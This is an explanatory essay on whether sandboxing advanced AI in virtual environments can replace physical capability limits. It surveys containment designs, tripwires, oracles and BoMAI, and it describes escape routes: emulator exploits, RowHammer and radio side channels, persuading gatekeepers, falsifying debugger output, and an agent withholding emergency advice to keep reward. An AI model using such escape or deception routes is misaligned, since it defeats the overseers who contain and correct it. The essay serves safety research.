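# Confining advanced AI to virtual environments: can a computational sandbox replace limits on physical capability?

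## What a computational sandbox is, and what it is meant to replace

A computational sandbox is a bounded computing environment in which a program can act only through the interfaces that its operators provide. Security engineers have used sandboxes for decades to run software they do not trust. In AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, the aim is more ambitious because the program might reason better than its makers. I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1966 for what might follow once such a machine existed, and philosophers and AI researchers have since asked whether people could keep it in an "AI box" that restricts what it learns and does. Engineering work on the idea is much more recent. *Guillotine* (2025), which presents a design for isolating malicious AI models, claims to be the first paper to work out confinement in detail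 at the level of computer systems.

Suppose a company has an AI that designs drugs, proves theorems and writes software better than any person. The AI may run any program on the machine that houses it, but it has no robots, laboratory, network connection or control over its own hardware. A person reads its answers off a screen and decides what to do with them. This arrangement is a computational sandbox. A different safety plan would let the same AI act in the world and restrict each dangerous capability separately, with measures such as a force limit on its robot arms, screening for the DNA it orders and a lock on the firmware of its chips. Each of these measures is a physical capability limit, a restriction on what an AI can do in the physical world, placed on its actuators, laboratories, materials or hardware. The question is whether the sandbox can replace all of these limits.

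A sandbox is attractive partly because nobody has to list every danger in advance. Separate limits on physical capabilities cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and a very capable AI may well find others. A sandbox applies what security engineers call least privilege. It gives the program only the few permissions its task requires and blocks everything else, including routes to harm that no one has thought of.

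### The parts of a sandbox

*Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions with the same essentials. A sandbox runs an untrusted application with minimal permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. NIST's example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could once run in a visitor's browser without giving it access to the visitor's documents.

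Developers now do much the same with AI agents, language models that call tools and run code on a user's behalf. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends running each component with a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no credentials unless somebody grants them explicitly. The protection is incomplete if the agent can reach any one of an unrestricted command line, a helper tool outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel.

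A game console emulated on a laptop illustrates the other terms. The emulator is a program that imitates the console's processor and memory closely enough to run its games. The host is the physical machine that runs the sandbox, along with the software directly on that machine. Here it is the laptop and its operating system. The game's platforms and coins make up a virtual environment, the simulated or software-defined world that a player inside the sandbox observes and acts on. The picture and sound leave the sandbox through an output channel, which is the permitted route for results. For an AI, the output channel might be a text window or a form with a few boxes to tick.

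The laptop can play these games because it is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Its processor wasn't built for the console's games, so the emulator has to translate the console's instructions into the laptop's. This translation adds overhead, which is the extra time, memory or energy a computation needs inside the sandbox compared with running it directly. If the emulator uses ten laptop instructions for every console instruction, a laptop no faster than the console needs ten hours for an hour of play. Players seldom notice the overhead because a modern laptop is vastly faster than an old console, but they would if the emulated machine were as fast as the laptop.

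A virtual environment simulates a world, while a sandbox limits what a program can access. People often build them together, but a program can have one without the other. A flight simulator on an ordinary networked computer has a virtual environment but little or no sandbox, and a calculator program that can access only its own memory is sandboxed but has no virtual environment. The proposal for advanced AI always requires a sandbox, but it requires a virtual environment only when the AI's task calls for one.

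*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses a thought experiment about a console game to show how the boundary might fail. An AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks) has the sole objective of getting a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them execute arbitrary code from within the game, and an AGI could use these to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte field. But the software that reports the score to the AGI may store it in a wider format, which would allow a higher score. To get that score, the AGI would exploit weaknesses in the emulator to reach the host. It would then be running its own code on a server, perhaps one with a network connection. None of this requires malice, because the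 AGI would treat a flaw in the emulator like any other feature of the game world that could raise its score.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. The glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) reserves "confinement" for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions or code that keeps it from moving objects, and uses "containment" for both these and measures that involve the rest of the world. By that glossary a sandbox is a form of confinement, which leaves open how much containment it needs around it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "sandbox" much more broadly, for any controlled and instrumented environment for evaluating AI under bounded risk, including supervised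 trials in the real world. That definition suits people who assess robots, but the older security sense is more useful for a plan to keep the AI out of the physical world.

### Computing, observing and changing

What an agent can do depends on what it can compute, observe and change. A chemist locked in a study with pencil and paper can still work out how to make a compound, but she cannot read the thermometer in the flask next door or heat the flask. A sandbox puts an AI in roughly her position. It leaves the AI free to compute but limits what it can observe and change to what the operators allow.

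Definitions of confinement differ on whether it must limit what an AI can observe as well as what it can affect. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes boxing as physical or informational containment that limits both sensors and actuators. Babcock and colleagues likewise require a container to block unintended inputs as well as unintended outputs. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* defines confinement only in terms of the AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, so an AI that read the entire internet through a one-way feed could still count as confined. The difference matters in practice because an AI that cannot act through such a feed can still learn a great deal from it about the people who will later read its answers and about the machine it runs on.

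An AI in any useful sandbox can still observe and change the world to some degree. It observes its virtual environment and whatever data the operators load into it, and a model trained on a large body of human text already has a great deal of second-hand observation. It also changes the outside world each time a person acts on its output. Babcock and colleagues cite a role-playing experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Other players later repeated the result. Games between humans are weak evidence about any particular AI, but these give some reason to doubt that a text window has no physical consequences.

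Even pure computing has physical effects. A working processor emits radio noise, and Babcock and colleagues point out that a program could signal to somebody outside by adjusting how it computes. Such radio leakage is a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect through which information crosses the sandbox boundary. They also mention RowHammer, an attack in which a program corrupts the machine's memory by triggering a hardware fault through computation alone. Researchers have carried it out from within a JavaScript interpreter, the part of a web browser that runs the code of untrusted pages. The hardware therefore has to enforce the line between computing and changing things, and ordinary hardware does so imperfectly.

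### Testing an AI and keeping it confined

Developers may put an AI in a sandbox temporarily, to find out whether it is safe to release, or keep it there permanently and use only its results. The designs can look alike, but the boundary has to meet very different requirements in each case.

Babcock and colleagues wrote about testing. Their container is there so that researchers can experiment on systems they do not fully understand and trust what they see. That purpose explains several of their requirements that have little to do with walls:

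- log files that the AI cannot alter,
- tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the run when the AI strays somewhere it should not be,
- runs that researchers can repeat exactly from the same inputs,
- a secure reset that restores the hardware to a clean state after each test.

No software available in 2016 met all their requirements, though they thought engineers could build software that did, largely from existing techniques. They also saw a circular problem, because researchers learn how capable and how hostile a system is by testing it, but have to choose how strong to make its container before they can test it.

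Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator can support repeated, low-risk experiments but cannot establish that a result holds in the real world without calibration and evidence that the result transfers. They give the hypothetical case of a robot-control model that passes a large suite of simulated trials and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulated gripper and clock behaved better than real ones do. Developers who use a sandbox for testing can go on to careful physical trials, but an AI that never leaves the sandbox cannot run its own, so people outside must do the physical checking for it.

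A sandbox could replace limits on physical capability only if the AI stayed inside permanently, which is a harder claim to defend than confinement during testing. An AI released after passing its tests gets a network connection and perhaps laboratories and robots, and someone must then decide what it may do with each of them.

The best-known form of the permanent arrangement is the oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on oracles, rates them as strictly safer than general AIs but not particularly safe, since people remain open to traps and manipulation and may come to depend on the answers. *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer* proposes a variant in which the AI is given a problem to solve inside a virtual room. It favours moving as much of the AI as possible, perhaps eventually all of it, into an extension of the room, because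 designers can rigorously define limits such as processing speed and storage there. If the AI then pursues its goal to an absurd extreme, the damage should stay in the virtual world, where people can detect it safely.

In either form, the boundary has to hold for as long as the AI runs, with no scheduled end or reset, and still let useful output through. Developers can restrict an AI's output to a handful of multiple-choice answers to stop it from persuading people to release it. Babcock and colleagues accept that this works but say it severely reduces the system's usefulness. A developer might tolerate that in a week-long test, but if the AI will spend its whole working life in the sandbox, the restricted output is all that anyone gets for the cost of building it. Similarly, overhead that is only a nuisance during a test would leave a permanently confined AI competing with faster, unconfined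 ones.

Several writers doubt that the most capable systems can be confined permanently. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that indefinite confinement is impossible for systems at the top of its scale of escape potential, but that people could benefit from a contained AGI in a limited capacity, given robust security in software, hardware and human procedure. IAI's *The AI containment problem* says that secure long-term confinement is unlikely, but that a good protocol may give researchers a little time to find a lasting solution. These judgements concern whether the AI would stay inside the sandbox. The case for the sandbox also depends on how much the AI could accomplish there.

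### The argument and the main objections

Defenders of the sandbox argue that a universal machine can run any program with some overhead, so an AI that keeps its computing but loses its physical reach remains nearly as useful. Arguing against a more ambitious plan to replace the Earth with a simulation of it, the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker (2008) objects that matter already performs immensely complex computations, for which no drastic shortcut exists. Other critics object that some facts can be learned only by experiment, so an AI without a laboratory cannot discover them however long it computes. Another objection is that a sandbox works only if someone already tightly controls the hardware that runs it and the matter around it, so it depends on the kind of physical limits it was meant to replace.

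## How the proposed sandboxes work

Some designs rely entirely on making the sandbox hard to escape. Others are meant to remove the AI's reasons to escape, either by hiding the outside world from it or by giving it goals that concern only the sandbox. The designs also differ in how much information can pass in and out, which largely determines what people could use the AI for.

### Sealed worlds and oracles

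The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that people should create the first human-level AIs inside simulated worlds. dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk he gave, lists the routes to superhuman intelligence that he considered. He thought direct programming would be very hard and learning still hard, and he doubted that anyone could extend an emulated brain. He considered simulated evolution the most plausible route because intelligence first arose through evolution. It could run faster in a virtual environment than in nature, and people could monitor it there, so he also considered it the safest route. He called the outcome a "leakproof singularity".

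The operators of a sandbox specify its physical laws and as little else as possible. The AIs inside may do whatever those laws allow, including building better AIs. People watch them and then decide whether to give them access to the real world. The scheme assumes that designers can write laws that make it impossible for the AIs to escape through anything they do inside. Chalmers's slogan for this was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that releases people from a simulation.

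Chalmers admitted that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people can't learn from a simulation without observing it, and observing it lets information out. He also wanted to keep information about people from leaking in, so he said the operators should not talk to the AIs and should avoid quirks in the virtual world that would suggest somebody designed it. He did not expect these measures to hold a superintelligence that was trying to get out, but he recommended them for the early stages, when people could study the systems and lower the barriers gradually, allowing limited communication first and physical bodies much later.

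Self-improvement is also a problem for his scheme. Video games usually run the physics of the world in one program and the minds of the characters in another, which is efficient. But an AI built that way could never find its own brain by examining its surroundings, so it could not improve its brain unless the designers gave it special access. If the designers build the brains out of simulated matter instead, the AIs can study them as human scientists study neurons, but the simulation then has to be far more detailed and requires far more computing power.

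An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, so it needs no simulated world. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* cites the version that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012, which takes open-ended questions. People give the AI questions and background data, it can run any computation, and they use or ignore its answers. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a manipulative one. To reduce that dependence, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed permitting only yes-or-no answers. In the strict form described in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the AI answers a few such questions, and a secure procedure shuffles the answers before anyone sees them.

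Twenty yes-or-no answers can convey at most 2²⁰ different messages, about a million, which is slightly more information than four letters of the alphabet can hold. This limit prevents the AI from sending a persuasive speech, but it also prevents it from sending a proof or the design of a drug. The operators could still ask whether a proof they already have is correct.

### Software containers

Computer security researchers start with the program rather than the conversation. Babcock and colleagues want to be able to treat everything an AI does as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function only takes inputs and returns a result, and a deterministic one always returns the same result for the same inputs. Squaring a number meets both conditions, while writing to a file breaks purity and reading the clock breaks determinism. In a container that met this standard, developers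 would choose the inputs, the container would return the results and a record of the computation, and any other traffic would count as a fault.

Determinism matters because it lets researchers repeat an event they did not understand. If an AI does something odd, they can add measuring instruments to the program, run it again on the same inputs and watch the same thing happen. Ordinary software does not guarantee this. When several processors work at once, the order in which they finish varies from run to run, which can introduce randomness into the program. Babcock and colleagues therefore require every chance element to come from an explicit random seed, a starting number that researchers can record and reuse. Experiments that share hardware must also be unable to communicate, because one could otherwise affect another and prevent an exact repeat.

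A debugger, a tool for examining a program's internal state, must also show programmers the computation that actually took place. An AI that controlled the debugger's display could show its developers a harmless computation while it performed another. For the same reason, the AI must not be able to remove its tripwires, or even study them closely.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* divides tripwires into technical and semantic ones. A technical tripwire responds only to how the program runs, so engineers can build one without knowing how the AI thinks. A semantic tripwire responds to what the AI is thinking, such as a plan to deceive its developers, so its designers need detailed knowledge of the AI's algorithms. According to the 2017 paper, designing the specific contents of semantic tripwires did not yet seem feasible.

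Since any single mechanism may contain a bug, both papers recommend layering several dissimilar ones. A program would have to defeat the inner layer before it could reach the next, and intrusion detectors would have a chance to stop the run in between. Layering is sensible engineering, but it works best against an adversary who rarely finds flaws. The 2017 paper reports that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product it checked in a public database of security flaws had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. It concludes that there is no reason to think any of them could withstand an intelligence greater than a human's. An AI able to find a flaw in one layer may well be able to find one in each, in which case the layers provide time and warning more than permanent security.

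Babcock and colleagues sort containment by what it costs the developer:

- Light containment costs about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Firewalls and ordinary virtual machines are examples.
- Medium containment involves noticeable compromises in performance or convenience, such as specialised hardware or constant outside supervision.
- Heavy containment severely hinders the work. It includes the shuffled yes-or-no answers, and encrypted sandboxes in which the computer processes data it cannot read.

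*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* predicts that responsible developers will accept costs within the same order of magnitude as their existing ones. It also predicts that heavy containment will not be feasible in a competitive race, because anyone who used it would fall behind. A later design, *Guillotine*, extends the engineering down to the hardware and the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs virtual machines.

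The 2017 paper presents containment as a way to develop AIs that would no longer need it. Such an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not resist their efforts, and it would have learned what people value. Learning human values conflicts with containment, however, because it requires information about people that would also help the AI manipulate them. The paper leaves open whether some selection of data would be enough for learning values but not for manipulation.

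The paper classifies letting an AI interact only with a virtual world that holds few clues about the real one as medium containment. For heavy containment, the designers would have to put all the AI's computations inside that world and prove that a complete description of it reveals nothing significant about the outside. The paper warns that this proof may not be tractable.

### Worlds whose inhabitants know nothing of ours

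Jake Cannell, a writer on brain-inspired AI, goes further in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. He would raise a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they believe, with good reason, that they are human. They would not try to escape, because they would have no evidence of anything outside. The operators would put information in only when they built the world, and afterwards they would only take information out. The inhabitants would live, study and invent, and the operators would collect their inventions. The inventions Cannell had in mind were faster computers and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a machine.

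The operators would have nearly unlimited powers. They could pause the world, rewind it, and listen to an inhabitant's inner monologue. Cannell also considered altering the world's history to keep dangerous subjects out of reach. In a world for brain research, computers could lag far behind. In a world for computer research, the available evidence could make brains look far more powerful than they are, so that building an AI would seem far off. He also compared a world with no sign of a creator with one in which the operators play a god who works miracles and promises heaven to inhabitants who work hard.

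These powers are hard to reconcile with his rule about information. The operators might send dreams, rearrange small details or take over minor characters. Every such intervention brings in some information from outside, and a booming voice from the sky brings in a great deal.

Cannell assumes that an efficient AI will loosely resemble a brain, and that physics favours many human-sized minds over one giant mind, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine. He also assumes that the operators can turn the AIs' thoughts into searchable text, so that a few people could supervise a very large population of them. When a commenter suggested having another AI do the monitoring, Cannell answered that this would defeat the purpose if the monitor had to be nearly as complex as the minds it watched.

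Other commenters doubted that minds modelled on humans would be safe, since people often treat those with less power badly. Commenters also debated whether the inhabitants would discover that they lived in a simulation. Cannell pointed out that humans cannot tell whether they live in one themselves. A commenter replied that he was at least confident that he did not live in one written by agents less intelligent than he was, because they would have programmed it sloppily. Humanity's failure to find flaws in its own universe is therefore poor evidence that AIs would fail to find them in a universe written by human programmers. Cannell made a more defensible claim in the same discussion when he called the sandbox an additional safeguard, to combine with other ways of making AI friendly.

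His later proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), uses simulated worlds for testing. Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) explains that LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Developers would build AIs with improved versions of the mechanisms behind human empathy and altruism and place them in simulation sandboxes, or simboxes. They would then measure how the AIs behave and revise the design over many rounds. The main output of the simbox is knowledge about which designs are trustworthy. The method assumes that the simulation captures the essence of the real problem. A simple world may not bring out the behaviour that matters, but a rich one costs more and gives the AIs more to reason about.

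Another proposal builds the operators' problem into the physics of the simulated world, so that its inhabitants work on the problem without knowing they are doing research. The world could be an online fantasy game in which a neural network of roughly human complexity controls each character. Food is scarce, but the sea washes up pebbles marked with digits and arithmetical signs. If a villager lines up pebbles reading 2 × 3 = 6, they crack open and release enough food to feed a village for a year. A false equation does nothing. Repeating a true equation gives one per cent less food each time, and the numbers that wash ashore grow longer over the years. After perhaps a few million simulated years, the society may have found a fast method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, which nobody in our world knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer.

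In the strictest version of this plan, a program deletes the entire world at the end and releases only one answer, provided that it passes an automatic check. Factoring suits this plan because multiplication quickly confirms the answer, and because every number has just one set of prime factors, so the AI has no choice about what a correct answer contains. If the operators ask for the factoring method instead, that protection weakens, since there are countless ways to write a working program and some could also do other things. The approach works only for problems that people can state precisely and check mechanically. It also requires a simulator without serious bugs and operators who don't look at the rest of the world before the program deletes it. The plan deliberately makes the inhabitants hungry, which raises a moral concern if they can suffer.

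### AIs whose goals stop at the boundary

An AI might know that it runs on a computer and still have no reason to interfere with the outside. Stuart Armstrong proposes an AI that lives in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and knows its rules completely. The AI considers two hypotheses, that its model of the virtual world is exactly right or that random errors occasionally flip bits in that world. Since a correctly running program produces no such errors, evidence of them would mean the real world was interfering. Armstrong gives the AI a shutdown button and a payoff that makes it press the button once it suspects interference strongly enough.

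If the model is right, the AI receives a score *u* between 0 and 1 for how well it has done its task. If errors occur, it receives 2. Each time step before the button press multiplies either payoff by a factor *r*, slightly below 1. An AI confident in its model therefore keeps working as long as the gain in *u* outweighs the discount, while waiting only reduces the payoff for an AI that suspects errors.

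How suspicious the AI must be before it stops working depends heavily on *r*. Suppose its score is 0.5 and one more step of work would raise it to 0.6. With *r* at 0.99, it takes that step unless it puts the probability of errors above about 82 per cent. With *r* at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. A more patient AI, with a higher *r*, does more work but tolerates more interference before it stops. Armstrong acknowledged that the formula could probably be improved.

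People give the AI in this sandbox a model of some part of the world and an objective, and it returns solutions within the model. In Armstrong's example, a search for drugs, people supply a library of compounds and the details of a site on a protein, and the AI lists the compounds most likely to bind there. People then test the top thousand. If none binds, they learn that their model of molecules is bad.

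He also gives an example of how using the results could be dangerous. Asked to cure the flu, the AI designs a virus that makes people almost immune but kills them a few years later. The AI does this without intending harm, because its objective omitted something. The danger grows as the model more closely matches the real world, which also makes the AI's solutions more useful.

Alex Mennen has developed a similar idea using toy worlds, simplified simulated worlds in which an AI tries to bring about some result. He says such an AI can be described as a physical program trying to get a physical computer into a certain state, in which case seizing more computers could help. It can also be described as an abstract computation trying to affect another abstract computation, as a mathematician cares about a theorem and not the paper it is written on. Nothing that happens in our world changes the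 result for this second kind of AI. People would watch a simulation of the process, copy any useful designs and, where a design failed in reality, correct the toy world's physics and try again.

A well-known accident shows the appeal of virtual environments. An evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It tested its circuits on real hardware and instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. In a simulation with no nearby computers, it would have had to find a real oscillator.

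Commenters objected that more real computing power would still serve the AI's goals. A chess program's goal concerns only the board, but the program chooses better moves if it can examine more positions. An AI with a purely virtual goal could likewise use extra processors to think harder about it. Mennen replied that the abstract AI has a fixed amount of abstract computing power. If people gave its physical copy more, they would be simulating a different process, and the original would gain nothing.

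The reply holds for an AI that identifies with the abstract process, but wanting a result in a toy world does not make an AI identify with that process. Its goal must also require it to reach the result with its original program and computing budget. One commenter thought building such an AI would be very hard. Another suspected that a capable AI searching for simpler models of the toy world might find one that also included our world, and would learn by experiment that its predictions were correct. Mennen saw a further danger in designs that contain an agent. An agent that looked harmless in the toy world might work out where it was once people had built it in reality, and act accordingly.

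### The agent in the sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that, under certain assumptions, their AI lacks interest in the outside world. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), learns by reinforcement, which means it chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. Its computer is in a sealed room with one door, along with a human operator. The agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a short text in reply, along with a reward between 0 and 1. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of steps, which make up an episode. The episode also ends if the operator leaves the room.

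The agent cares only about reward in the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward. Taking over the world would therefore earn it no more reward, even if it knew how to do so. The operator sits in the room and types the rewards, because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need human judgement to score. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure.

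The agent learns the effects of its actions by comparing many world models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards. Before each episode, it picks the most probable model and uses it to plan. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from them. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has a limited amount to learn, and the probability that the mentor takes over falls towards zero. In a forum post about the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen explains that a human does the exploring because an agent with unlimited curiosity might try something catastrophic just to find out whether it produced a reward.

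Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any margin, there is a point after which the agent's expected reward in an episode never falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin. They conjecture that the agent will do far better than the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent initially gives some probability to the true model of its environment and to the mentor's true way of acting. To be sure of including both, the agent must consider an enormous collection of models, some of which simulate the entire world. They acknowledge that nobody could run this agent.

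The simple safety argument has a gap, because two world models can agree on everything the agent has seen but disagree about where reward comes from. In one model, reward is the number the operator types, while in the other it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well, but an agent using the second would have a reason to care about what happens outside the room. The final version of the proof therefore relies on a "Space Requirements Assumption", roughly that modelling events outside the room takes more memory, so that the agent comes to favour the simpler model. Cohen and colleagues tested this assumption empirically but did not prove it. They conclude that the agent is probably unambitious in the limit, after enough episodes. Cohen suspects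 that it would be unambitious from the start, but the theorem does not establish this.

A more ordinary weakness came up in the discussion under the forum post. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the agent says yes, the operator leaves the room and the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so it says no. Cohen accepted that the agent can reliably do only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly that the agent learns to give answers that look good to a human, which may not be good answers. He also questioned whether the design could compete with less restricted systems. With only two actions at each of 100 steps, a complete search would cover 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10³⁰. Cohen expected practical versions to use a search that needs less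 computation, and agreed that somebody would then have to check whether the safety argument still held.

BoMAI gives the most precise account of why a confined AI might have no incentive to escape, but that account depends on a physical limit. It assumes a room that lets nothing through until the door opens.

### Can any procedure decide which programs are harmful?

A separate objection, made in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, is that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. If correct, this would defeat all these designs. The argument builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

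The paper imagines a perfect safety inspector. This is a procedure, called Harm, that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. A second procedure, Control, blocks the program if Harm reports danger and otherwise lets it run. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an operation that harms people.
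3. T cannot harm anybody while it runs, since it is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if T halts, and harmless if T runs for ever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the inspector. Its verdict on harm also reveals whether T halts.
5. The inspector would then solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So there is no such inspector.

For example, suppose T checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have long conjectured that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The inspector would have to settle the conjecture to say whether the matching HaltHarm is dangerous.

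To apply this theorem to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent program can run any computation, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. The authors acknowledge that approximate methods might work with a small rate of error, and that engineers can prove programs safe if they consider only certain kinds of program. But the authors doubt that such restrictions would suit a superintelligence, which they expect to have powerful sensors and to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change.

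The proof is correct, but it uses an unusually demanding definition of containment, under which a control strategy must stop every harmful program and permit every harmless one. A sandbox puts all programs under the same restrictions, so it does not need to identify the dangerous ones. A browser running Java applets, for instance, did not have to predict which of them would misuse the visitor's documents. A rule that blocks everything is trivial to compute and never permits a harmful program.

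The third step of the proof even relies on T being harmless, whatever it computes, because it has no connection to the outside. If the operators run all of HaltHarm under the same conditions, its last instruction has nothing to act on. HaltHarm can cause harm only because the proof assumes that the program's language contains a harmful operation, and a sandbox is meant to leave such operations out. The operators also don't have to know whether T would ever stop, because they can switch it off after an hour.

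Somebody must still verify that the boundary works as intended. The theorem does not prevent this, because it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, and the sandbox is one particular program. Its designers can keep it small and write it so that they can prove it correct, even if the AI inside is far too complicated for such a proof. A proof about software applies to the real machine only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

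The same difficulty arises in a milder form at the output channel. A drug design is harmless as a string of symbols but may be deadly once someone manufactures it, so people have to judge what the AI gives them. Their judgment need not be perfect, because they can reject anything they don't understand or can't check, though this discards some good answers. An operator can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but no calculation available today can show that a new drug is safe, so a cautious operator without a laboratory would have to refuse most drug designs. The paper's remaining argument against the sandbox is that an AI under such restrictions could not help with the most important problems, and computability theory has no bearing on that claim.

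## The argument that computation alone loses little capability

A confined AI can help with an epidemic or a warming climate only to the extent that the help consists of computing. Defenders of the sandbox think that most of it does. Their argument has four premises:

1. A universal machine can run every program that any other computer can run.
2. Physical processes are computable, so a program can reproduce whatever a chemical reaction, a wind tunnel or a brain does.
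3. The extra cost of doing this inside a sandbox is tolerable.
4. Most of what people want from an advanced AI is the result of a computation, such as a proof, a design, a forecast or a piece of software.

If all four hold, an AI that keeps its computer and loses its hands remains nearly as useful as before.

Critics attack different parts of the argument. Those who point to slow emulators, or to the computing power that a detailed simulated world would need, dispute the premise about computing resources. Rucker's objection that matter computes without shortcuts is also mainly about resources, but a critic who thinks some physical processes are beyond any computer rejects the premise that physics is computable. Critics who say some facts come only from experiment deny that computation can deliver most of what we want, because it would lack the facts it needs to start from. A critic who says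 a sandbox depends on physical control can accept all four premises, because they concern only how useful the AI would be.

The argument has no standard statement. Its parts come from computer science, physics and futurist writing, and proposals for AI sandboxes tend to take them for granted. An online essay, *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (2026), comes close to stating it. The essay starts from the worry that modern technology gives individuals enough power to end civilisation, and it proposes moving most intelligent agents into virtual space to avoid the need for total surveillance. The risks would remain, but the most dangerous actions would take place in a few tightly controlled areas while everyday life stayed mostly free. This safety argument appeals only to people who already believe that agents in virtual space could do most of what they value.

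In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Cannell allowed the virtual world to be science fiction or even fantasy, as long as its designers could build in the science and technology they wanted the AIs to work on. He recognized that if the designers changed too much, the AIs would be less help in developing faster computers or uploading.

### Universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. A machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand end and needs only two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

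Turing then showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine's tape holds another machine's rule table and data. The universal machine repeatedly looks up the rule for the current symbol, makes the change and records the new position. People can give it a new task by changing only what is on the tape. *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (Nielsen, 2015) compares this versatility to that of a car that could also serve as a bicycle, an airplane, a submarine and a spaceship. The main practical limit is memory, because a real sandbox lacks the endless tape of Turing's machine and can run only the programs that fit.

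A related result measures how much longer a program has to be when it moves from one universal machine to another. Write K_U(x) for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes machine U print the string x. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for V, written in U's language, with length c. U prints x when it runs this interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, a program of ten billion bits grows by 0.001%.

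K counts the bits in a program but ignores the steps it takes to run, so the theorem does not show that moving into a sandbox adds little running time. A program that tries every possible key to a cipher is a few lines long on any machine. If the key has 256 bits, the program may have to make 2²⁵⁶ attempts, about 10⁷⁷, which no computer could ever finish. People who want to defend the premise that the extra running time is tolerable have to measure how long real programs take.

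### When the program has to act

The invariance theorem also concerns only programs that print something, whereas an AI may have to act and respond to what happens next. Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) that this undermines claims about how a software superintelligence would behave. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so its behaviour depends on the interpreter as well as the code. Bennett calls the idea of intelligent software separate from any hardware "computational dualism", after the philosophical division between mental and physical substance. He proposes an alternative based on pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes.

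His objection has little force for tasks without interaction. Predicting a sequence is the standard example, and the best-known ideal predictor is due to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction. Nobody can run it in full, because it considers every possible program, but its mistakes are easy to count:

1. Some unknown program produces a string of bits, and the predictor has to guess each bit before it appears.
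2. The predictor gives every program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more. With a suitable way of writing programs, all the weights together come to no more than 1.
3. It guesses whichever bit the greater weight of programs favours, then discards the programs that were wrong.
4. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, and after m mistakes no more than 2⁻ᵐ is left.
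5. The true program is never wrong, so the predictor never discards it. If the program is K bits long, its weight of 2⁻ᴷ is still there, which means that m cannot be greater than K.

On a different universal machine, the true program is at most c bits longer, so the limit on the number of mistakes rises by at most c, even if the string is infinite.

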